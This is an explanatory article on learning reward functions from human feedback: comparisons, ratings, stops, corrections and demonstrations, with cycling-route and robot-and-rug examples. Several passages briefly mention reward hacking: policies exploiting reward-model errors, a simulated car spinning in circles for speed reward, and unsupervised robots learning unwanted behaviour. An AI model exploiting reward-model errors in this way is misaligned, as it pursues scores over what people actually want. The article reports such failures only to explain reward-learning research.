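# Learning reward functions from human feedback other than pairwise comparisons

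## Reward functions and what a comparison leaves out

A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour, giving higher numbers to behaviour that people want more. AI developers need such rules for reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries things out, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scores well. The rule is easy to write for a board game but hard to write for most of what people want from a household robot or a chatbot, and a hand-written rule can go wrong in ways its writer did not foresee. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and learned to spin in circles instead of driving down the road. In reward learning, people instead give some kind of feedback, and a program estimates which reward function would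 explain it.

Consider an app that plans a cyclist's ride home. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, here one complete ride with its streets and turns. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt with its response, or a whole run of an agent. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, here how the app picks a turn at each junction. Suppose the rider's own reward function subtracts 0.1 points for every minute of riding and another 0.2 for every minute in heavy traffic. These numbers describe what the rider wants, even though the rider could not state them.

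| Route | Minutes | Minutes in traffic | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 10 | −4.0 |
| Canal path | 30 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Back streets | 22 | 2 | −2.6 |

A reward model is a learned estimate of the reward function, usually a neural network. If the app's reward model includes the rider's dislike of long rides but not of traffic, a policy that follows it takes the main road. The rider gets a reward of −4.0 when −2.6 was available. The difference of 1.4 is the regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. The rider cares about regret, but computing it requires the true reward function, so researchers can measure it exactly only in experiments where they wrote that function themselves.

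### The standard procedure

Most reward models for language models are learned from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as a loop of choosing pairs to ask about, collecting the answers, fitting a reward model to them, and training the policy against that model.

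The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes the version for language models. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. People then compare its responses, and the developers fit a reward model to these choices, usually by adapting the same language model to output a single score. The language model then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert explains that the reward model takes the place of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and a policy optimised hard against it will exploit its errors. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage of a longer training process.

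Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R is the reward of a trajectory. The canal path's reward is one point higher than the main road's, so the rider picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The back streets and the canal path differ by only 0.4, so the probability that the rider picks the better of the two falls to 0.60. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) sets out a wider model that treats many human signals as choices, and this formula is one case of it.

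Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Each recorded choice adds a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability that the current reward model gives to that choice. If the model scores the canal path one point higher than the alternative, a vote for the canal adds 0.31 to the loss; if it scores the canal one point lower, the same vote adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss over all votes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the fit recovers people's actual choice probabilities if one score per item can account for the odds on every pair. If no such scores exist, fitting still returns the scores whose predictions come closest to the data.

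Comparisons became the standard for good reasons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that people typically made fewer ordering errors, and usually took much less time, when they compared two items directly than when they scored each item and the scores were sorted. Comparing items also takes less skill than producing them. Most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer even if they couldn't write the clearer one themselves.

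### What one answer leaves out

Suppose the app shows the main road and the canal path, and the rider picks the canal.

That answer doesn't show how much better the canal is. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a gap from how often people choose one side, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that frequency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats both improvements as the same size. Most datasets also have only one vote per pair, so there is no frequency to measure. This becomes a problem when training has to trade one prompt against another. In their example, one model removes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 points, while a second model does better on two other prompts by 0.2 points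 each. Counting wins favours the second model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can pick the most preferred model in every such case.

To fix this, they ask people how much they would pay for the improvement. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. Reward estimates trained on the stated amounts had 56% less squared error on held-out amounts than estimates trained on plain choices. This is partly expected because the test used the same kind of data as the training, but it does show that the amounts were not just noise.

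Easier ways to measure preference strength have a mixed record. For Llama 2, Meta trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of two responses when labellers had marked a strong preference, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at scale. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert notes that labellers often use a graded scale (early work on Claude had eight points), but that almost everyone discards the strength of the preference before training by reducing the answers to "chosen" and "rejected".

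The rider's answer also doesn't show whether either route is acceptable, since the rider might prefer the bus to both. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and the scores have no natural zero. This matters most for systems that generate several responses and return the one with the highest score, because the winner may be the least bad of a poor set. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) also let labellers reject every response, and fix the reward of that option at zero. If the bus is worth −3.5 to the rider, setting it to zero gives the canal path a score of +0.5 and the main road −0.5, so a positive score now marks an acceptable route. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that a system returned as its best more than doubled when it chose from 32 candidates instead of 1.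 A stopping rule based on the new zero point cut such failures by 70% in a test on the sentiment of film reviews.

People use a reject option when they have one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models. About 17% of the votes were "both are bad", and an interface with only two buttons would have recorded each of these as a win for one of the models. But the votes also show why many developers prefer relative judgments. In fourteen pairs of models that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, even though the models were fixed versions. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes had no trend in 2024. The votes end in August 2024 and cover old models, but Chen and colleagues propose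 that people's standards rise as they get used to better systems, and there is no reason for that to have stopped. A label for acceptability therefore needs a date, and ideally some fixed reference items that people judge again in each period.

A comparison also doesn't show which feature decided the choice. A rider might prefer the canal path because it has no traffic, because it runs beside water, or because it has no hills. A reward model that assigns reward to water explains the choice as well as one that assigns reward to quiet, but could send the rider along a dockside road full of lorries. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) measures this problem in simulated control tasks. The reward models were trained on 52,326 comparisons and could observe every feature on which the preferences depended. They predicted held-out comparisons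 about as accurately as those in their training data, yet policies trained against them did very badly under the true reward. A developer who reports only accuracy on comparisons therefore hasn't ruled out high regret. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that adding a stated reason to each choice leads to significantly less of this confusion than the best existing methods that lack reasons.

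People sometimes choose between two options based on something they don't value. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses labellers who do not look closely at everything and fall back on a default, such as a preference for familiar formats or short answers. Choices that follow a consistent default fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. If the default is strong enough, the fitted scores reverse the order that the same people would give on reflection, and the quality of the fit does not reveal the reversal.

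Finally, the back streets were better than both routes on the screen, but the rider had no way to tell the app. Palan and colleagues point out that any comparison gives the learner information about only one trajectory relative to one other. They find comparisons more accurate than demonstrations but less informative.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that an answer with two possible values carries at most one bit. A fallible person supplies less. If the app holds two reward functions equally likely, one that puts the canal a point ahead and one that puts it a point behind, the rider's answer yields about 0.16 bits under the Bradley–Terry model. More comparisons close some of the gaps. Varied pairs can separate a taste for water from a taste for quiet, and new pairs may bring in the back streets if the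 app proposes them. But no number of forced choices between routes will show where zero lies on the reward scale.

### Other kinds of feedback

Comparisons are one of many ways people can express what they want. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies the feedback in them along nine dimensions. For someone building a system, the most useful dimension is the person's intent, which may be to judge behaviour, demonstrate it, or state what matters about it.

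| Kind | What the person does | With the cycling app | What it can add to a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Judges behaviour | Gives a ride two stars out of five | Whether the ride was acceptable |
| Instructive | Shows what to do | Turns off the main road and goes home by the back streets | An option the app had not proposed |
| Descriptive | States what matters | Tells the app that traffic is worse than a detour | Which part decided |

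Comparisons themselves are evaluative, as are ratings and thumbs up or down. Demonstrations and corrections are instructive. Rules and remarks about features are descriptive.

People who are free to choose how they give feedback use several kinds. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a teaching game in which one coached the other by text message. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of the episodes, descriptive feedback in 34%, and direct instructions in only 6%. Teachers tended to start by describing what was valuable and to switch to praise and criticism as the learner improved. Instructions may have been rare because, in this game, describing the best path in words was harder than naming what to look for. Someone who teaches a robot by guiding its arm doesn't have to put the path into words.

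Feedback also differs in whether the person means to teach. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls feedback explicit when the person gives it deliberately to communicate, and implicit when it is a side effect of something they do for other reasons, such as grimacing or glancing at an object about to fall. Implicit signals are plentiful and take no extra effort from the person, but they are harder to interpret. The survey classes emergency stops as implicit, since someone who hits the button is trying to prevent an accident, not to teach. Metz and colleagues use "implicit" more broadly, to include gestures and spoken remarks, because a program has to interpret them before it can use them, even when the person was plainly giving an order.

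Who initiates the feedback also matters. When a system asks for a rating, the developer knows which trajectories people saw and why. People who volunteer a rating choose when to give it, often because something was very good or very bad, and their silence the rest of the time may or may not mean they approve.

### What a builder has to decide

Anyone building a reward model from such signals must first decide what to record, because no one can later recover what the interface didn't store. For a comparison, the record should include at least the options shown, the date, any tie or rejection, and whether the system asked for the feedback.

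The next decision is how to model what a piece of feedback implies about the reward function. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) train their reward models to predict ratings as numbers, but they turn each correction into a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original, and each demonstration into one in which it is preferred to random behaviour. Other translations are possible and would give different reward models from the same data.

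After that the builder has to check that the signal means what the model assumes, preferably by training a policy and looking at what it does, because accuracy on held-out comparisons revealed little in the simulated control tasks. It makes sense to decide what to ask for next only after this check, since a learner that interprets its feedback wrongly will also be wrong about which question would help most. The last decision is how to combine sources. Palan and colleagues use a few demonstrations to find roughly where a user's reward function, such as the rider's, lies, and then use comparisons to fill in the detail.

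## Modelling a human signal as a choice

A person who stops a robot chooses not to let it carry on, even though they have not compared two trajectories. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan build a general method on this observation by treating a signal as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick options with higher reward. The choice is implicit when nobody listed the options, and it is evidence about the reward even if the person did not intend to teach.

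The method has four steps.

1. Name the choice set, meaning the options from which the person chose. For a stop, these are pressing the button and leaving it alone.
2. Name the grounding function, which maps each option to the trajectory, or distribution of trajectories, that it stands for. A reward function scores trajectories, so it can't score a button press directly. Pressing the button stands for a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, and leaving it alone stands for the one the robot was about to complete.
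3. Write the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choice if a given reward function were the true one.
4. Update the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate reward function once the choice is known.

For the third step, Jeon, Milli and Dragan use a formula known as the Boltzmann model:

P(c | R) = e^(β·R(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β·R(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option that the person chose, ψ is the grounding function, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option stands for a distribution of trajectories, R(ψ(c)) is their average reward. The rationality coefficient β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. When the options are two trajectories and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

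The fourth step applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood and then dividing each product by their sum so that the results sum to one. The posterior after one signal is the prior for the next.

### A robot and a rug

A robot has to reach the far side of a room with a rug in the middle. It can cross the rug, go around it or stop. The builder assigns equal probability to three candidate reward functions and sets β to 1. Each trajectory's return is its total reward.

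| Reward function | Cross | Around | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rug is harmless | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Crossing is mildly bad | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Crossing is very bad | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the person sees "cross" and "around" and prefers "around". The probability of that answer is e² / (e² + e³), or 0.27, if the rug is harmless, 0.73 if crossing is mildly bad, and 0.98 if crossing is very bad. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives the posteriors in the first row below. The other rows repeat the calculation for a person who stops the robot as it is about to cross, and for one who demonstrates going around. Each cell lists the harmless, mildly bad and very bad cases in that order.

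| Signal | Likelihoods | Posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers "around" to "cross" | 0.27, 0.73, 0.98 | 0.14, 0.37, 0.50 |
| Stops the robot | 0.05, 0.27, 0.88 | 0.04, 0.22, 0.74 |
| Demonstrates "around" | 0.26, 0.67, 0.87 | 0.14, 0.37, 0.48 |

The stop is the strongest evidence that crossing the rug is very bad, because the person chose halting over crossing. If crossing were only mildly bad, the robot would still gain a point by finishing the trip, and the person would usually let it. In the comparison, the alternative is going around, which is better than crossing whether crossing is mildly or very bad, so the person's answer does little to distinguish the two cases.

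The demonstration gives almost the same posteriors as the comparison because the person picks the same trajectory. They differ slightly because halting is now an option. The person is more likely to halt when crossing is terrible, so adding this option lowers the probability of "around" slightly more in that case.

The extra option matters more when the builder doesn't know whether the trip is worth making. Suppose both routes in the mildly bad case were worth three points less, so that the returns were −2, −1 and 0. The comparison can't distinguish this version from the original, because the gap between the routes is the same. But the demonstration is 2.7 times as likely under the original, because someone who thought the trip wasn't worth making would probably have shown the robot standing still.

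These differences affect what the robot does in a new situation. Suppose a box blocks the way around, so the robot must cross or halt. With equal priors, crossing has an expected return of 0.67, and a robot that maximises expected return will cross. The expected return of crossing is −0.22 after the comparison, −0.16 after the demonstration and −1.13 after the stop. The robot now halts in all three cases, but only the stop leaves little doubt about the decision.

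As β goes to infinity the person stops making mistakes, and the likelihood turns into a set of constraints:

R(ψ(c)) ≥ R(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in the choice set

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as contact with the rug and arrival at the goal, each constraint is linear in the weights. It rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the space of possible weights. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) expresses comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and stops as constraints of this kind. A comparison, correction or stop contributes one constraint, while a demonstration contributes many, because the person passed over many alternatives.

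Constraints are easy to compute with, but they don't allow for human error. In the rug example, the comparison and the demonstration each rule out "harmless" and leave the other two reward functions with a probability of 0.50 each. The stop rules out everything except "very bad". Yet a person with β = 1 who finds crossing only mildly bad would press the button 27% of the time, and a learner that assumed infinite β would then be certain of the wrong reward function, which no later feedback could correct.

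### Fitting other signals into the framework

The same recipe covers signals that look quite different from one another.

| Signal | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
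| Stop | Press the button, or leave it alone | Staying put from then on, or the trajectory as planned |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | For +1, what the robot did; for −1, what the person had expected |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer could have written | The behaviour it produces in the designer's training environments |
| State of the world | Every state in which the robot could have found the room | The past human behaviours that end in that state, all equally likely |

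A proxy reward is a reward function that a designer wrote by hand and checked in only a few environments. The framework treats it as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it, so the robot can stay cautious in environments the designer never tested. The last row covers evidence that people leave behind. For example, if a rug in a busy room is spotless, people have probably been walking around it.

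Spoken instructions can also be modelled as choices. "Avoid the rug" corresponds to all the trajectories that stay off the rug, including halting. But the choice set also contains "stop", which a person who wanted the robot to halt could have said. Because the person chose "avoid the rug" instead, the robot can infer that it should still make the trip.

Several signals in the table can be modelled as choices only after changes to the original methods. Earlier work on stops described a game with a single move, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan had to extend it to a robot partway through a task. Their model of punishment relies on evidence that people judge a robot against what they expected it to do. The robot usually can't observe that expectation, so the builder has to supply the expected trajectory.

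The change to the model for the state of the world is harder to accept. The original method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have produced the room, so one sensible history is enough to explain a clean rug. The version in the table averages the returns of those histories before it applies the exponential. Suppose a clean rug has one possible history with a return of 3 and nine with a return of −2. Averaging the returns first gives the clean rug a weight of 0.22, while averaging the ten exponentials gives 2.13. The original method seems the better model here because people choose what to do, not an average over every history that would leave the room looking the same.

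Ratings fit the notation but not the Boltzmann model. Metz and colleagues extend the table to ratings and descriptions of features in an appendix to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. Their choice set for a rating pairs the trajectory with each possible score, and their grounding function maps every pair to the trajectory alone. With these definitions, the Boltzmann formula makes every score equally likely under every reward function, so the rating carries no information. Metz and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the trajectory's reward to equal the rating, a sensible rule that does not follow from the formula.

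Even where the formula applies, someone has to guess the implicit choice set. In the calculation for the stop, the person could only press the button or do nothing. If the builder thinks the person could also have steered the robot around the rug, the same button press gives posteriors of 0.14, 0.37 and 0.48 instead of 0.04, 0.22 and 0.74. Halting is worse than going around under all three reward functions, so the stop now looks like a mistake and provides much less information about the rug. A wrong guess about the options can therefore mislead the learner even when the person behaves exactly as the formula predicts.

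### Why the formula is exponential

Jeon, Milli and Dragan derive the Boltzmann formula from the idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices earn, on average, ε less than the best available reward. Many probability distributions over the options meet this condition. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, which means it is the most spread out and adds the fewest further assumptions.

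For options with probabilities p and rewards r, the problem is to maximise −Σ p ln p, subject to Σ p = 1 and Σ p·r = r_max − ε. Attach a multiplier β to the condition on the reward and λ to the condition on the total, and set the derivative with respect to each p to zero:

−ln p − 1 + β·r + λ = 0

This gives p proportional to e^(β·r), where the rationality coefficient β is the multiplier that makes the average reward equal the required value. A larger shortfall ε means a smaller β, and a person who does no better than chance has β = 0.

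If crossing the rug is mildly bad, a demonstrator with β = 1 earns 1.58 on average when 2 is available, a shortfall of 0.42. The same β implies a shortfall of 0.36 if the rug is harmless and 0.30 if crossing it is very bad. Nearly everyone holds β fixed across the candidate reward functions, which implicitly assumes that the person's standard for "good enough" varies somewhat with the reward function.

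The derivation also constrains only the average. Someone who takes the first acceptable option, which is closer to the everyday meaning of settling, would choose almost evenly among the acceptable options and never pick the rest, so the Boltzmann formula describes that person badly. The derivation provides a reasonable default for a builder who knows roughly how well people choose but nothing about how they do it.

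*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) reviews several other arguments that lead to the same formula, including some that assume people perceive rewards with random error and some that assume gathering information takes effort. The argument most useful to a builder starts from independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the odds of choosing one option over another don't change when other options are added or removed.

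Suppose these odds depend only on the difference in reward, through some function f. Then the odds of A against B, multiplied by the odds of B against C, must equal the odds of A against C. So f(x)·f(y) = f(x + y), and the only increasing functions with that property are exponentials. The argument only works with at least three options, because any increasing curve would satisfy the condition if there were two. The exponential in the Bradley–Terry model is therefore an extra assumption when people only compare pairs.

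Pitis uses the condition to say how an artificial agent should choose, but people can violate it. The usual failure involves near-duplicate options. If a language model has eleven equally good responses and ten of them are paraphrases of each other, the Boltzmann formula gives those ten a combined probability of about 91%. In the rug example, suppose the builder counts three almost identical lines across the rug as separate options. The same demonstration of "around" then gives posteriors of 0.08, 0.32 and 0.60 instead of 0.14, 0.37 and 0.48.

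Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this on people. One group chose between a route to the left of an obstacle and an equally long route to the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same map with two more routes on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but 41% went left. Their alternative model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are, and it predicted no change from 47.5%. Only 37 people saw the larger set, so the exact share is uncertain, but it differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction and did not differ significantly from the LESS prediction.

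Pitis describes another remedy: sort the options into groups, model the choice of a group first, and then apply the Boltzmann formula within that group. Both remedies require someone to decide which options count as similar. A simple way to test whether a system needs either is to offer people the same two options with and without a third that resembles one of them, and check whether the odds between the original two change.

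### What the model assumes about the person

None of these arguments determines the value of β. As Pitis points out, choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. Doubling every return in the rug example and halving β would leave every likelihood unchanged. A builder who learns from one kind of feedback can therefore set β to 1 and let the scale of the learned rewards adjust. With two kinds, the ratio between their coefficients determines how much weight each kind gets, and rescaling the rewards cannot correct a mistake in that ratio.

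Researchers have often used one default value of β for every type of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) asks whether they should instead fit β to real data for each type. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β between individual comparisons, according to how reliable each judgment is likely to be.

A lower β models a person's choices as noisier but still assumes that they depend on the true reward of each option. Someone who is still learning what they like can't base their choices on the true reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) replaces the true reward in the formula with the person's current estimate of it, and assumes that the estimate approaches the true reward over time.

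People may also be wrong about what the robot is doing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models choices as depending on the return that a person believes a trajectory has. This matters for stops because not pressing the button is also a choice. If the robot crosses the rug and nobody intervenes, the standard calculation gives posteriors of 0.53, 0.41 and 0.07, so the probability of "very bad" drops from one in three to about one in fifteen. This is reasonable if the person was watching and knew where the robot was heading. If they expected it to turn, or had left the room, the robot has learned to cross a rug it should avoid. A log of stops therefore needs to record whether anyone was supervising and what they could see.

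### From a likelihood to an algorithm

The rug example has three trajectories and three candidate reward functions, so both sums are short, but in a real task they become enormous. A robot with four possible moves at each of twenty steps has about a trillion action sequences, and computing the likelihood of one demonstration requires a sum over all of them. Bayes' rule then requires another sum over all possible reward functions. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MAVRL* that the framework "does not by itself yield a scalable method" for learning from several kinds of feedback at once.

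One shortcut is to keep only the reward function that best fits the data, which is how most reward models for language models work. This avoids summing over reward functions but also discards the uncertainty that made the robot halt when the box blocked its way.

Another option is to sample some alternatives and ignore the rest, though the answer can then depend on the sample. Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug, and repeated the inference with ten different samples of alternative trajectories. When people had to keep the mug away from a laptop, the posteriors from a single demonstration varied more between samples under the Boltzmann model than under LESS. The difference disappeared with 300 or more alternatives. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent than LESS, so LESS does not always reduce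 the dependence on the sample. Repeating the inference with a fresh sample is a simple check for any system that samples alternatives.

A third approach treats each step of a demonstration as a separate choice, so the sum covers only the actions available at that step. But the value of an action depends on everything that follows, and computing it normally means solving the planning problem again for each candidate reward function.

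Baur and colleagues avoid this by training two neural networks together. One predicts each action's reward, with a margin of uncertainty, and the other predicts the action's long-term value. They train the networks to make the observed feedback likely while staying consistent with each other. On small grid tasks, their method took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for a standard method that samples from the posterior, and it produced policies that performed as well as or better than the standard method's.

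They also gave up the idea that every signal is a Boltzmann choice. Their likelihood for a rating divides the reward scale into intervals, one for each score, and their likelihood for a stop rises as the robot's mistakes accumulate. They kept the most useful part of the framework, in which each signal has its own likelihood and all the likelihoods depend on the same reward function. The feedback in these experiments was simulated, so the results show that the computation is feasible but not whether people behave as the likelihoods assume.

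### Working with sets of reward functions

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn each piece of feedback into the set of reward functions compatible with it, without assigning them probabilities. The true reward function must lie in every one of these sets, so more feedback leaves fewer candidates. They then choose the action whose worst possible loss across the remaining candidates is smallest. They criticize most existing methods for picking an arbitrary candidate and treating it as the true reward function.

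In the rug example, treating the comparison as error-free leaves two possibilities for crossing the rug, "mildly bad" and "very bad". If a box blocks the way around, crossing could score up to 2 points less than the better option and halting up to 1 point less, so the robot halts to keep its worst-case loss small. A robot using a method that happened to pick "mildly bad" would have crossed. The builder also learns, without having to invent a prior, that the missing information could lose the robot at most 1 point in this task.

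This approach has the same weakness as infinite β. If the person stops the robot in one session and prefers crossing to going around in another, no reward function in the example is compatible with both. Lazzati and Metelli's framework can also accept weaker statements, such as that a demonstration was within some margin of the best, but someone has to know the margin. A likelihood that allows for mistakes is safer for casual feedback from ordinary users. Worst-case reasoning suits a small amount of carefully checked feedback on a task where errors have serious consequences.

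In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study what unlimited feedback from a given source could reveal about the reward function. They group together reward functions that would produce identical data. The data cannot distinguish between reward functions in the same group, but this ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same decision.

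A person who never errs will always prefer "around" to "cross", whether crossing is mildly or very bad, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish the two cases. This does no harm while the way around is open, because it is the best route in both. Once the box blocks that route, the reward function favours crossing if crossing is mildly bad and halting if it is very bad, so the builder needs a different kind of feedback, such as a stop. If the person has β = 1, many repeated comparisons can distinguish the cases, because the person will choose "around" about 73% of the time if crossing is mildly bad and 98% if it is very bad. But this works only if the builder has the right β, because a less reliable person who thinks crossing is very bad can also choose "around" 73% of the time.

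## Demonstrations and examples of the goal

A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces by doing the task, such as driving the robot across the room with a joystick or writing the answer a language model should have given. The Boltzmann model treats it as one choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. Baur and colleagues use a common variant that treats it as a series of smaller choices, one per step:

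P(demonstration | R) = Π e^(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(β·Q(s, b))

The product runs over the steps of the demonstration. At each step, s is the current state, a is the action the person took, and the sum runs over every action b available in s. Q(s, a) is the action value, the total reward from taking action a and then acting as well as possible under R. The formula needs action values because a single step, such as the first metre of the way around the rug, often earns no reward by itself and is worth taking only because it leads to reward later.

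Suppose the person drives the robot from the doorway, and once it starts across the rug it must finish crossing. The action values at the doorway are then the returns from the earlier table, so choosing "around" there gives the same posteriors as the whole demonstration did before. The robot is next beside the wall, where carrying on is worth 2 and halting is worth 0 under all three reward functions. The person therefore carries on with probability 0.88 under all three, so this step multiplies their likelihoods by the same number and leaves the posteriors unchanged. A step provides information only if the candidate reward functions give different probabilities for the action taken.

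A demonstration constrains the reward function tightly along its own path and weakly elsewhere, because the person chose one action over the others only at the states they visited. Someone who goes around a rug never stands on it, so the demonstration doesn't show whether a robot that has strayed onto the rug should back off or hurry across. A neural network will still output a score for those states, but the score depends on how the network happens to generalise.

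### Copying the behaviour

Behaviour cloning skips the reward function and trains a policy to take the action the person took in each state. It is simple because it requires no planning, but without a reward function the builder can't score a new trajectory or plan another route when a box blocks the demonstrated one.

A copy also repeats the person's mistakes. A demonstrator with β = 1 who finds crossing mildly bad still crosses on 24% of trips and halts on 9%. A perfect copy does the same, so it also falls short of the best return by an average of 0.42 per trip. A robot that infers the reward function from enough of these trips goes around every time and gets the best return.

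A policy that copies demonstrations imperfectly does worse as tasks get longer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a bound on the regret of behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the task's length. It grows this fast because one wrong action can take the policy into states that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to err again. If a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erring at each step and never recovers, it spends on average about 5 steps of a 100-step task off the demonstrated path, but about 19 of a 200-step task.

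With a reward function, the policy can practise recovering from its own mistakes, but only if the reward function is right in the states that follow a mistake, where demonstrations constrain it least. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) addresses this by training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour, and rewarding the policy for behaviour that the classifier labels as a demonstration. Because the classifier is trained on the policy's mistakes, it learns to give them low scores.

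### Clumsy demonstrators

Suppose a person thinks crossing the rug is very bad but lets the robot slip onto it in their only demonstration. The table shows the posterior probabilities that crossing is harmless, mildly bad or very bad, under three assumptions about the person's reliability.

| Assumed β | Posteriors after the slip |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.73, 0.25, 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.44, 0.34, 0.22 |

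A builder who overestimates the person's skill will be almost certain of the wrong answer after one slip. A low β lets later feedback correct the mistake but also makes good demonstrations less informative. With β = 0.2, a clean demonstration of "around" raises the probability of "very bad" only from 0.33 to 0.39.

The coefficient β only describes random errors, which average out over many demonstrations. But if a joystick can't make tight turns, every demonstration will swing wide, and more demonstrations will raise the probability that the learner assigns to people preferring wide turns. Removing trajectories that the person could not have produced with the joystick from the choice set corrects this. People who demonstrate in order to teach may also exaggerate on purpose, which neither β nor the smaller choice set accounts for.

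### Rewards from written answers

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of one). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to raise the probability of each token in a written answer. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is behaviour cloning. The model learns what good answers usually look like, including format, tone and typical content. But training includes no worse answers for comparison, so it gives the model no direct evidence of which parts of an answer mattered or how bad a given mistake would be.

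There are practical reasons to learn a reward model from the same answers instead of from preference labels. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that preference labels are noisy and expensive, and that sharing data with labellers can raise privacy concerns. Many organisations also already have good answers written by their own staff.

One approach is to read the reward off the fine-tuned model. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of a method for learning rewards from demonstrations, and that the fine-tuned model π satisfies

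log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the text after adding token a, and V is the value of a state under a formula that also rewards randomness. Over a whole answer the V terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the prompt. The log-probability of an answer is therefore its total reward minus a constant.

This reward favours short answers when used directly, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. Li and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. They trained four models on the resulting reward. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the new models to the fine-tuned ones in 55–67% of comparisons. Without the subtraction, the figure was 40–51%.

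The proof doesn't show that the recovered reward matches what the writers cared about, because any language model is the best policy for a reward equal to its own log-probabilities if the objective also rewards randomness. The win rates are better evidence that the recovered reward is useful, although language models wrote the demonstrations in this experiment.

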